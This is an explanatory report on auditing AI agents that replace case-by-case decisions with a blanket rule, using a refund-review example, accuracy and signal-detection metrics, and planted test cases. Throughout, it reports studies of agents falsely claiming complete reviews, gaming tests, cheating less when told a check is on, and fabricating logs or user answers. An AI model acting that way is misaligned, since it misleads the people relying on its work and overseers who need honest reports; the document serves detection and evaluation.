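# Detecting agents that silently replace case-by-case judgment with a blanket rule

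## What it means to replace judgment with a blanket rule

An AI system deciding many similar cases can stop assessing them one at a time, apply one decision or one crude rule to all of them, and still report that it looked at each. Suppose a retailer gives an AI agent 200 refund requests and a written policy that grants a refund to a customer with a receipt if the item was returned within 30 days or was faulty. Under this policy, 170 of the requests should be approved and 30 refused. The agent has to open each request, decide it, and send the retailer a short report at the end.

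Four agents do this job and report having reviewed every request, but only Agent C did. Agent A approves everything. Agent B approves requests under $100 and refuses the rest. Agent C reads each request and applies the policy, with some mistakes. Agent D reads the first 60 requests and applies the policy to them, then approves the remaining 140 unread.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act in a complex environment to achieve goals. It is usually a large language model (LLM) with tools for opening files, running scripts and entering decisions. An LLM judge is a language model that grades or checks the work of people or other models. The run record is the log of an agent's steps: the files it opened, the tools it called, the scripts it wrote and the text it produced.

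Each refund request is a case, and the 200 requests form a batch, whether the agent receives them in one prompt or works through them over many steps. Receipt, return date and fault are the decisive facts, because a change in any one of them can change the correct decision under the retailer's criteria. Price is not decisive, because it is not part of the policy.

### The three conditions

An agent has replaced judgment with a blanket rule when the task asks it to assess each case individually, its decisions do not depend on the decisive facts, and anyone reading its report would conclude that it had assessed the cases.

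A little notation makes the condition about decisive facts exact. Write a case as x = (r, t, q, s), where r records whether there is a receipt, t is the number of days before the item came back, q records whether it was faulty, and s stands for everything else, such as the price or the length of the customer's message. The policy is a function g that uses only r, t and q. The agent's decision is a function f(x), and for A and B it looks like this:

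- Agent A: f(x) = approve, for every x.
- Agent B: f(x) = approve if the price in s is under $100, otherwise refuse.

A follows a constant rule, which gives the same decision for every case. That decision is A's default decision, and in real work it tends to be the commonest or the safest one available. B follows a one-feature rule, in which the decision turns on a single superficial property. Both are blanket rules because f(r, t, q, s) = f(r′, t′, q′, s) for any values of the decisive facts: swap the receipt, the date and the fault for different ones, leave the rest alone, and the decision stays put. (Language models often choose their words with some randomness, so strictly it is the probability of approval that stays put.)

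This condition requires dependence, which is stronger than correlation. If the retailer's expensive goods tend to come back late, B will refuse many late returns, and its decisions will partly match the policy even though B never uses the date. B approves a $40 return made on day 10, and would still approve it if it were made on day 300.

D is a mixture, with f(x) = g(x) for the first 60 cases and f(x) = approve from the 61st on. D switches based on a case's place in the queue, which has no bearing on whether the customer is owed money. It therefore applies a constant rule to 70% of the batch, but an auditor who checked only the first 60 cases would find nothing wrong.

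People replaced case-by-case judgment with blanket rules before AI agents existed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Nobody could have assessed a patient that quickly, though we can't tell from the speed alone what rule selected the claims for denial.

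False reporting is the condition with the best published evidence for AI agents, but nearly all of it comes from coding and file review, where the agent doesn't make a series of decisions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the false claims in such reports by type, and the largest subtype, with 110 claims, is overstated completeness. In one run, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The report was false because the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, but the agent hadn't applied a blanket rule.

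Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied behavior closer to Agent D's in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, five jobs that each required reviewing a set of files, then checked the run records to see which files the agents had read. They counted a file as touched if the agent had read even one line unique to it. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5%, its report didn't mention the gap.

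Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, against 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that something remained to be checked, which separates those runs from the behaviour at issue. The team built its scenarios to be demanding, so the percentages should not carry over to a folder of short refund requests. Some agents did read only part of the material and then report misleadingly on it, which is half of what D does. The other half, filling in decisions for the unread cases, was not part of the task.

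A broken promise about method is weaker evidence of a blanket rule. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, ran older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o on tasks that called for opening fifty files individually. Under the default wording, all six models failed to do so in all 60 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then ignored it ten times out of ten. When the prompt expressly forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time, while GPT-4o still never did. Shin measured whether the models followed a procedure, but identifying a blanket rule requires knowing what their decisions depended on. An agent that loads all fifty files in one call could still decide each case on the right facts.

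None of the three conditions concerns motive. An agent might meet them through reward hacking (scoring well on the measure used for training or evaluation without doing what that measure was meant to assess) or for a more ordinary reason. Smyth and colleagues likewise define overclaiming by comparing the agent's report with its run record, without guessing at intent.

### Why accuracy misleads

The obvious way to check the four agents is to count their correct decisions. Agent A does rather well on this measure, getting 170 out of 200 right (85%) without opening a single request. Its score is due entirely to the base rate, the share of cases for which a given decision is correct.

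To compare all four, suppose that 160 of the requests are for items under $100 and that 15% of requests deserve refusal, whether the item is cheap or expensive. Suppose also that C gets one in ten good requests and one in ten bad requests wrong, that the bad requests are spread evenly through the folder, and that D makes no mistakes on the 60 it reads.

| Agent | Requests approved | Good requests approved (of 170) | Bad requests refused (of 30) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
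|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 170 | 0 | 85% | 50% |
| B | 160 | 136 | 6 | 71% | 50% |
| C | 156 | 153 | 27 | 90% | 90% |
| D | 191 | 170 | 9 | 89.5% | 65% |

C and D have practically the same accuracy, although D never looked at 140 of the requests. Balanced accuracy shows the difference between them. It averages the share of good cases that the agent approves and the share of bad cases that it refuses, so the 30 refusals count as much as the 170 easy approvals. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between LLM judges. In one example, they compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and had an accuracy of 85%, while the other caught only 57% but had an accuracy of 90%. Both were discriminating between responses, yet a judge that passed everything unread would have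 had a higher accuracy than either, at 91.7%.

The same paper has a formula that brings out what is missing from A's work. If a share p of requests deserves approval, the share that an agent approves is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

where TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of good requests it approves and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of bad ones it approves. The difference TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, is how strongly the agent's output responds to a change in the requests. Imagine that a wave of fraud cuts the share of deserving requests from 85% to 40%. C's approvals drop from 78% to 42%. A still approves 100%, and B still approves 80% so long as price remains unrelated to merit. For both of them J is 0, as is kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance.

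However, a J of 0 or a long run of approvals does not prove that an agent is using a blanket rule, because several kinds of agent that have hidden nothing can produce either.

### Four lookalikes

The most innocent explanation is that every case in the batch deserves the same answer. The retailer's website may already turn away anyone without a receipt and a recent purchase, so that all 200 requests reaching the agent are good ones. A perfect reader would then approve every one. Its f is constant on this batch, though not in general, so the 200 decisions can't distinguish it from A. To tell them apart, an auditor needs at least one case that deserves a different answer.

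Another lookalike is a strict or lenient threshold. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how an observer decides whether a signal is present, separates how well the observer can tell signal from noise (the sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence it wants before it responds (the criterion, c). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses this separation to study when language models act, with the usual formulas:

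d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

For the refund job, let H be the share of bad requests that the agent refuses and FA the share of good requests that it refuses. Then d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2, where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. C has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 0. A lenient agent that refuses only 12 of the 30 bad requests and 1 of the 170 good ones approves 187 requests, nearly as many as D. Yet its d′ is about 2.3, so it can tell good requests from bad almost as well as C can. Its c of about 1.4 means that it requires much more evidence before refusing, a bias that the retailer might even prefer. B has a d′ of exactly 0, which means that its decisions do not distinguish good requests from bad.

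The formulas give no answer for A, because H and FA are both 0 and z(0) is minus infinity. The batch also can't distinguish A from an agent with a threshold that no case in it reaches, because both make the same 200 decisions. Only a more flagrant case could separate them. If no possible case would reach the threshold, that agent is also applying a constant rule.

Shifts in the threshold are also easy to mistake for changes in ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) discusses how a long account of the steps behind a recommendation might affect language models that oversee other systems. It might make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′. Or it might make the models more doubtful, which would move the threshold c towards rejection and cause more false alarms on correct work. Counting rejections would not show which had happened.

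A rule may also be openly stated. If the retailer tells B to approve anything under $100 without review, B is following orders and the task no longer requires individual assessment. If B chooses the rule itself but discloses it at the top of its report, the replacement isn't silent, though B may still have done the job badly. Some projects set out to produce rules. mySociety's *Using LLMs to write text classification rules* (2025) describes having a language model write text-matching patterns that assign labels, then revise the patterns until no label is missing or wrong. Singapore's administrative law similarly lets officials adopt a policy to guide their decisions, as long as they stay willing to give each case genuine consideration.

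Disclosure should excuse a blanket rule only if the retailer, having read the report, would know which requests nobody had assessed. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, describes agents that skip parts of large tasks and mention it, if at all, in a limitations section worded so that the reader cannot tell that the agent left the work out. That kind of disclosure should not be enough.

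The hardest lookalike to rule out is a model that tries to judge each case but cannot tell the cases apart. For example, the receipts might be blurred photographs that the model cannot read, so it approves nearly everything. Its decisions could match A's, with a J near 0, but its statement that it reviewed every request would be true. Greenblatt concedes that for many of the failures he saw, it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is ability.

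Smyth and colleagues designed their test to address this. They made sure that the files fit in each model's context window, and checked beforehand that a model given only the relevant files would report every planted defect. In the full runs, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so they missed the unread defects mostly because they had not read all the evidence. An auditor can run a similar check on the refunds by giving the agent one of its wrongly approved requests on its own. If the agent now refuses the request, it can evidently apply the policy, but the auditor still can't tell whether it skipped the request the first time or lost track of it among 199 others.

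## Why agents do it, and when it counts as reward hacking

Reading a refund request takes an agent time and tokens. Whether that effort is rewarded depends on how the retailer scores the work now, or how the AI company scored such work when it trained the model.

### What reading is worth

Agent C's plain accuracy of 0.90 is only 0.05 higher than Agent A's 0.85, so Agent A does better overall if the effort of reading the whole batch counts for more than 0.05 on the same scale.

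The margin is thin because C's mistakes eat most of it. C catches 27 bad requests that A lets through, but it also refuses 17 good ones that A approves, for a net gain of 10 decisions in 200. With p again the share of requests that deserve approval,

gain from reading = (1 − FPR) × (1 − p) − (1 − TPR) × p

For C, the gain is 0.9 − p, which is zero at p = 0.90. At p = 0.95, C scores 0.05 less than an agent that opened nothing, even if reading takes no effort. A default decision does better against an honest but imperfect reader as the batch becomes more lopsided.

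Under balanced accuracy, reading raises the score by 0.40, eight times as much as before. This gain is half of Youden's J, which doesn't depend on p, so a lopsided batch no longer helps A.

Balanced accuracy can still favor B, which decides by price. Suppose that 25 of the 30 bad requests happened to be among the 40 expensive ones. B would then get 180 decisions right, the same 90% as C, and a balanced accuracy of 87%, after looking only at each request's price. Balanced accuracy removes the reward for a constant rule, but it does much less about a one-feature rule when the feature happens to track the right answer.

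A scoring scheme can also encourage blanket approval if it gives no points for passing a request to a human or deducts too little for mistakes. If passing a request on and deciding it wrongly both earn nothing, approving an unread request earns 0.85 on average, while admitting that nobody assessed it earns zero. Blind approval becomes the worse choice only when the deduction for a wrong decision exceeds about 5.7 times what a right one earns.

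The other is that one kind of mistake may go unnoticed. Customers complain when they are wrongly refused, but not when they get money they weren't owed. If the retailer counts justified complaints, it will find 17 for C and none for A.

### How training can produce a default

A deployed agent usually isn't scored on refunds. Scores matter mainly in reinforcement learning, where a company samples a model's answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models with rewards that checked only one of two possible verdicts, which is similar to the retailer's problem with complaints.

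In their programming task, the model reads a Python function and answers CORRECT or BUGGY. It must back up BUGGY with an input on which the function fails, and a program tests that input. CORRECT needs no support and always pays an amount b. So when the function has a bug, the model can collect b for certain by calling it correct, or try for a larger payment r that it receives only if its counterexample works. If its counterexamples work a share v of the time, looking for the bug pays better on average when

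v × r / b > 1

The refund version would reward the agent for any approval, but for a refusal only when the agent cites a reason that a checker can confirm.

The simple inequality predicted the results rather well. Across seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as collapsed when the model gives the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where the unchecked verdict is wrong. Most runs that started below 1 collapsed, but a model could avoid collapse if its proofs or counterexamples improved fast enough. To isolate the effect of that improvement, they ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate, regardless of quality. On logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between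 68% and 85% in all four models with a real checker, while all four with random rewards collapsed.

On harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the lottery models ended with the honest verdict on at most 0.2% of those items. Models in the logic task also gave the unchecked verdict on at least 97.5% of the puzzles where it was right. Together, these results mean that the models gave practically the same answer every time, which is a constant rule and more than a bias. However, these models had only about three billion parameters, saw one puzzle at a time, and wrote no report about a batch.

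Items on which the default is correct also push the model towards using it on the other items. Each time the model is rewarded for calling a sound program CORRECT, training makes it slightly more likely to call buggy programs CORRECT. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore replace the 1 in the inequality with 1 + κ, where κ measures this pull. κ starts large and fades as the model's answers on the sound programs settle. Runs just above the threshold first dipped towards the default, on code nearly to zero, and then recovered. Half of the programs in their set were sound, so the pull should be stronger in a folder where 85% of requests deserve approval and the default is to approve.

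Raising the reward for the harder verdict doesn't solve the problem alone. At a reward ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of sound programs correct, a heavy bias in the other direction. Similarly, an agent rewarded too much for answering "I don't know" can learn to say it about everything, and escalating every refund to a human is also a constant rule.

### Scores that a constant rule has won

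Anyone who builds an evaluation can make the same mistake as a trainer. The best-known demonstration is *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024), which introduced a "null model" that returns one fixed reply to every instruction. The paper reports that the null model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares replies. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, which use LLM judges too. The researchers crafted the reply to fool the judges, without access to the benchmarks' instructions. Because they built the null model to follow a constant rule, the result exposes a weakness in the scoring but doesn't show whether an agent would find such a rule by itself.

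*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark on which an agent could score well without crafting a response. The airline part of τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests under a company's rules. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returned nothing at all therefore passed 38% of the tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

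The 38% is a base rate, like A's 85%. The benchmark checked the outcome of each task, and for those tasks doing nothing had the same outcome as a well-judged refusal. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to task design, arguing that a task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested. They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without resolving any of them. Before trusting an agent's score on a batch, an auditor can calculate the score an agent would have got by doing nothing.

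### Skipped work in ordinary use

It is harder to establish whether agents given real jobs behave like this. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research is the most detailed description of skipped work, and it rests mostly on one person's use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the parts that were tricky and hard to check. When a reviewing AI pointed out a gap, the agent cited nonexistent time constraints. Greenblatt eventually required it to confirm in writing that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes did so without having completed the checklist.

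Much of this happened late in a job. Opus 4.5 often wrapped up just before it ran out of context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Opus 4.6, with a window of a million tokens, tended to wrap up at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suspects that training penalized length, or that long runs risked being cut off and failing, so stopping early led to higher reward. That would fit Agent D better than Agent A. If reading had the same downside for every request and each earned the same 0.05, an agent would do best by reading all of them or none. Reading 60 and then stopping makes sense only if the downside grows along the way, as it would when the context window fills.

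Greenblatt calls the broader problem "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it to training on tasks that graders can't check well, which has rewarded work that looks finished. The evidence for this cause is indirect, since nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the rewards. Greenblatt also warned that these observations came from unusually hard and autonomous tasks, and that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see much less of this behavior.

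Readers objected to the post from both sides. An AI company employee replied that the models don't plan around their training, don't scheme against oversight, and generally admit their failures when asked. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions but was less sure that no model games its training. Another reader thought many of the failures were on the border between alignment and capability, so calling them misalignment didn't resolve much. A third thought the post was too mild because everything in it was consistent with models doing their best to produce whatever training had rewarded.

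Greenblatt found that asking agents "did you complete the full instructions?" usually got an immediate no. An agent that can answer correctly has some access to what it skipped, yet its report implied that it had finished. This gives an auditor some evidence that the agent didn't simply fail to notice the omission, though the question itself may prompt the agent to check for the first time.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would become much rarer within a year. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, had improved on many of them. Smyth and colleagues' tests of newer models show that the underlying behaviour had not gone away, but because they used different tasks, they can't show whether the forecast was right.

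A larger study measured a narrower behavior and found a lower rate. Researchers collected 8,600 real coding sessions from their own organization and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents. They had Claude Opus 5 score each session against a written rubric and a second model argue against every severe finding. About 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, meaning a misleading claim of success that was either flagrant or had serious consequences. The researchers chose not to measure laziness because they found neglect hard to prove from a transcript, so the 1.8% figure doesn't show how often agents skip cases.

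One of their sessions comes close to the refund problem. The agent's job was to interview a user and record the answers, but its questioning tool was broken and all sixteen questions came back blank. After each blank, the agent made up a specific choice for the user, and it then saved the list as the user's decisions. Because the made-up answers differed, an auditor looking for a long run of identical decisions would have found nothing odd.

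### Does the agent respond to who is checking?

To learn why an agent cuts corners, researchers have to change what it stands to gain and see whether its behaviour changes. A 2026 study did this with DeepSeek v4 Pro, using coding jobs that the model could pretend to finish. The study called the behaviour "task gaming".

The first job was to make a chart-drawing program run in under 150 milliseconds without altering the charts. The agent was supposed to mark its work ready if it succeeded and withdraw it otherwise. It could see that the automatic test for speed and correctness was temporarily off. In 2 of 77 runs, it hit the target by degrading the charts, reasoned that the test would not catch this, and marked the work ready. The researchers restarted one of those runs many times from a point shortly before that decision. When they inserted a notice that the test was on again, the cheating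 disappeared. A notice that the test was still off had at most a minor effect, so simply being reminded of the test cannot explain the change.

The second job varied the strength of the grader. The agent had to install a check that would examine every Python file for type errors, then get its own work past that check. The project already contained 258 errors. In 69 of 100 runs the agent didn't fix them, typically writing a check that covered only the files being submitted at the time. When the prompt stated that a grader would inspect the check, the agent gamed the task less, and the drop was larger when the grader was a senior engineer than when it was a simple pattern-matching script. When the grader was a script, the agent often guessed what pattern it would look for and wrote a check to match.

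In the third job, the agent had to write a function that recognizes prime numbers and pass six tests, one of which wrongly treated 7 as not prime. An honest solution received five-sixths of the reward under partial credit and nothing under all-or-nothing scoring. DeepSeek v4 Pro rigged its function to satisfy the faulty test more than ten times as often when the scoring was all-or-nothing. Giving it a way to ask the user for help cut the rate from 12.2% to 0.4%. For refunds, this suggests that it is risky to set a strict pass mark without giving the agent a way to refer unclear cases to someone.

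These results are evidence against a fixed reflex, but another version of the chart job complicates them. The researchers made the timings erratic, which gave the agent an excuse to believe it had met the target. It marked the work ready in 73 of 96 restarts, and in 55 of 57 after the notice that the test was on again. In its written reasoning, it was content to leave the matter to the test. The same model had responded sharply to oversight on nearly the same job, but in this version it did not respond at all.

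The effect of announcing a check also depends on what the check covers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to guess a secret number and could cheat by opening the file that contained it. It cheated much less when told that a grader would review every command it ran. When told that the grader would review only its log of guesses, it cheated about as often as before (45 of 94 runs, against 41 of 98), and in 26 of those 45 runs it fabricated log entries.

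None of these jobs involved a batch of cases, so none shows a blanket rule. They show that models can adjust their shortcuts to how their work is scored and checked. Some of the evidence is also weak. The clearest result on oversight comes from restarts of a single run, and the model could not have earned full marks honestly on the prime-number job.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, studied something closer to case-by-case decisions. They gave three models short texts about people who shared a name with a celebrity and asked for each person's occupation, age group and country, using only the text. Some texts mentioned none of these, so the only correct label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the celebrity's occupation for 17.0% of these texts, but never did so when the same text used an invented name.

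Wang and Song then kept the texts fixed and added one sentence to the instructions.

| Added sentence | Unsupported occupation labels from GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| The batch has thousands of items, so work fast | 20.0% |
| Inaccurate annotators will be removed | 25.7% |
| A bonus for every label other than "cannot determine" | 29.3% |
| The person may only share a celebrity's name | 0% |

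The last row is evidence against inability, since GPT-5.6 Luna could give the right label after a one-line reminder. The threat produced more unsupported labels, even though it sounds like a demand for care. But this was still a bias in how the model filled gaps. When the text stated a different occupation, the model followed the text, so its labels did depend on the decisive facts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at or below 0.1% under the standard instruction, the speed request, the threat and the bonus, so a tendency in one model is poor evidence about another, even one of the same generation.

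The incentive may not fully explain the 29.3%. A sentence promising a bonus for specific labels also suggests what the person giving the task wants, and GPT-5.6 Luna may have taken it as an instruction. A cleaner experiment would change the chance of being checked and keep the criteria for a correct answer the same.

### Three readings and how to tell them apart

Suppose Agent A has approved all 200 refunds. It may be gaming a score or a check, approving requests without reading them because it expects not to be caught. It may have a learned habit, perhaps one that training once rewarded, that it applies whether or not anyone is watching. Or it may be unable to do the job because it can't read the receipts or keep track of so many requests.

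Reward hacking doesn't correspond exactly to the first of these. If the retailer is running an evaluation scored on accuracy, A's 85% is reward hacking unless it came from a sincere attempt that failed. On live refunds with no score, the same approvals count as reward hacking only if they carry over from training that rewarded them. The collapsed models in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments fit both descriptions, because they learned the default from the reward and it then became how they answered. An outsider who sees only the finished agent can rarely trace a habit back to a reward.

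The auditor can still find out what the agent responds to now by changing the incentive or the oversight while keeping the cases fixed. For the refunds, the auditor would run fresh copies of the agent on the same 200 requests with three sets of instructions. The first is the original. The second adds that a manager will re-check a random sample of decisions against the customers' files. The third instead adds a sentence of similar length saying that the manager's re-checks are still on hold, to control for the effect of mentioning re-checks at all.

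| Reading | Original instructions | Re-checks on | Re-checks on hold | A bad request given alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the score or check | J near 0 | J rises | J near 0 | Refuses, if it expects a check |
| Learned habit | J near 0 | J near 0 | J near 0 | Often refuses |
| Cannot tell cases apart | J near 0 | J near 0 | J near 0 | Approves |

If J rises under both notices, the mention of checking was enough, and the agent probably had a habit that a reminder can break. The single request in the last column is the weakest part of the design. It doesn't show whether the agent skipped requests or lost track of them, and a habit strong enough to survive in a batch of one can look like inability. In Bottman and Oblomkov's easier logic task, a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could still recover the right answer after the model had stopped giving it.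 That rules out one kind of inability, but using a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of cases with known answers.

The auditor should compare J rather than the number of refusals, because an agent that expects scrutiny might only shift its threshold and refuse more good requests along with the bad ones.

Auditors also need to run each set of instructions many times. An agent adopts a constant rule once and applies it to every case, so 200 approvals in one run are closer to one observation than to 200. DeepSeek v4 Pro degraded the charts and hid it in only 2 of 77 runs, so an auditor who ran the job five times would most likely have missed the behavior. Asking the agent for its reasons can't replace repeated runs, because models that misreport their work often don't write a plan to do so in their reasoning.

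Finally, the re-check in the notice has to cover the decisions themselves. GPT-OSS-120B's forged logs show what can happen when an agent knows that a reviewer will look only at the paperwork. The retailer could end up with 200 acceptable-looking reasons for approval even though nobody had read any of the refund requests.

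## Choosing the test cases and checking the spread of decisions

Comparing J across sets of instructions works only if the auditor knows which requests should be refused. The refund example includes the correct decisions, but a real auditor usually has only the agent's decisions, so the audit starts with working out the correct ones.

### Planted cases

A planted case is one that the auditor adds to the batch already knowing the correct answer. For the refunds, it could be an invented request from a customer with no receipt, or an old request on which two managers independently reached the same decision. It has to look like the other cases, or the agent may treat it differently.

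The planted cases need to include some that deserve approval and some that deserve refusal. If they all deserve approval, Agent A gets every one right, and if they all deserve refusal, so does an agent that refuses everything. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) reports an experiment in which online workers checked statements that a program had extracted from databases. Some test questions required a yes and others a no, so nobody could pass by clicking the same answer every time.

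The mix of planted answers matters too. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. In the test data, 82.67% of the products deserved the label "Not Matching". Five groups of workers received known-answer questions, and the share of "Not Matching" answers ranged from 8% to 84% across the groups. As that share rose, the average worker's accuracy rose from 69% to 79%. But a worker who labelled everything "Not Matching" would have scored 82.67%, higher than all five averages. When Le and colleagues instead took the majority label for each product, accuracy peaked at 87.67% in the group with the most even mix.

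The workers had learned the mix of labels from feedback on the known-answer questions and leaned towards the common label. They still used the other labels, so this was a bias and not a constant rule. The groups were also small, with fewer than forty workers in each passing the training. For an agent, the lesson is to include known-answer questions with an even mix of labels and give no feedback until it has finished the batch.

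Planted cases also have to contradict the shortcut that the agent is likely to take. Bad requests are enough to expose A, but Agent B's price rule does nearly as well as C when 25 of the 30 bad requests happen to be expensive. The auditor can break the link between price and merit by planting equal numbers of every combination:

| | Under $100 | $100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves approval | 4 | 4 |
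| Deserves refusal | 4 | 4 |

On these 16 cases, B approves everything in the left column and refuses everything in the right, so it gets half of each row wrong and its J is 0. C should get about 14 right.

The auditor doesn't know in advance that the rule uses price. It might use the length of the customer's message or the word "broken". Sixteen cases are enough to balance several such features at once, for example by making half of the messages in each row long and half short. A rule that uses a feature nobody thought of can still go undetected. Changing one fact in a request and leaving the rest the same is a more direct test of what a decision depends on. At least one of the bad requests should also be flagrant, such as a request to return an undamaged item after 300 days without a receipt, to distinguish A from an agent with a very lenient threshold.

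### How many to plant, and where

One missed planted case is weak evidence that an agent is applying a blanket rule. C overlooks one bad request in ten, and people fail much easier checks. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites a finding by Curran and Hauser that some survey respondents answered an attention-check question incorrectly even after reading it aloud.

Several misses in a row are another matter. If an agent catches a share h of bad requests and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses m planted ones in a row is

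(1 − h)^m

For C, h is 0.9, so the chance of missing three in a row is 0.1%. This chance depends heavily on h. The lenient agent described earlier refuses only 12 of the 30 bad requests, so it would miss three in a row 22% of the time. The auditor would need ten planted cases to bring that below 1%. To estimate h, the auditor can give the planted cases to fresh copies of the agent one at a time. The cases should also fail the policy in different ways, since three requests with the same kind of illegible receipt amount to little more than one test.

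Agent D reads the first 60 requests and approves the rest, so every case planted among those 60 makes it look better. Survey researchers have studied the same pattern in people and call it careless responding, which *More than just noise* defines as answering without reading the questions or adequately processing them. In one experiment from *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024), people filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire carefully and then did it again. The second time, the researchers told some of them to answer carelessly throughout and others only in the last third.

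The questionnaire contained eight bogus items, statements that any attentive person should answer the same way. The researchers set the cutoff so that the items wrongly flagged 1% of careful questionnaires. The items caught 85% of the people who were careless throughout, but only 17% of those who were careless in the last third. If the eight items were spread evenly, only two or three would have fallen in that third.

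For the refunds, the auditor can divide the folder into quarters and plant one case of each combination in each quarter. D then receives at least four bad planted requests after it has stopped reading, and approves them all. C would approve all four in about one in 10,000 audits.

Sixteen is within the range that rules of thumb for human workers suggest, though at the low end. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a recommendation to use the square root of the number of answers a worker gives, which would be about 14 here. *Swift Linked Data Miner* recommends 10–20%, which would be 20 to 40. Both recommendations are meant for estimating how good a worker is, and a blanket rule is a much larger fault than a slightly higher error rate. The auditor should write new cases for each audit, because workers learn to recognize and flag planted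 questions when the pool is small, and a later agent may have seen old cases in its training data.

A large batch can create a false suspicion that an agent is using a blanket rule. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), every model did noticeably worse with more than 200 items in one prompt and nearly collapsed beyond 1,000. This suggests that the models were unable to handle so many items, and at such sizes that inability would be hard to distinguish from a blanket rule. Overload is a less likely explanation in small batches of short texts. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) tested eight models on 3,962 tweets and found that accuracy stayed stable for most of them with up to 100 tweets per prompt.

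### The spread of decisions

An auditor can learn something from the decisions before scoring any of them. The simplest measure is the share of the commonest decision, which is 100% for A. Entropy uses the shares of all the possible decisions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of cases that received decision i. With two possible decisions, H runs from 0 bits, when every case gets the same one, to 1 bit, when they are equally common. The correct answers to the refunds have an entropy of 0.61 bits. A third measure, the longest run of identical decisions, takes the order of the cases into account.

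| | Share of commonest decision | Entropy (bits) | Longest run of approvals | Refusals in the last 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 0.61 | about 21 | 21 |
| A | 100% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 0.72 | about 17 | 28 |
| C | 78% | 0.76 | about 15 | about 31 |
| D | 95.5% | 0.26 | at least 140 | 0 |

The runs for the correct answers, B and C are the lengths to expect if the requests arrive in random order.

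A stands out on every measure and D on most of them, but B does not stand out. B refuses 40 requests, and its entropy is closer to that of the correct answers than C's is. An auditor who trusted the agent with the most realistic spread would prefer B, which applied a price rule, to C, which read the requests. These measures count how many cases received each decision, not which cases received it, so they detect constant rules but miss rules based on one feature.

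The expected runs come from a formula that Schilling (1994) derives in *Long Run Predictions*. Suppose an agent approves a share p of n requests. It refuses about n(1 − p) of them, and after each refusal a new run of approvals can begin. About n(1 − p)p^R of those runs reach length R. Setting this number to 1 and solving for R gives the typical longest run:

R = log(n(1 − p)) / log(1/p)

With n = 200 and p = 0.85, R is about 21. Schilling also describes how much the longest run varies by chance, which implies that 95% of such batches would have a longest run between about 13 and 44. D's run of at least 140 is far outside this range.

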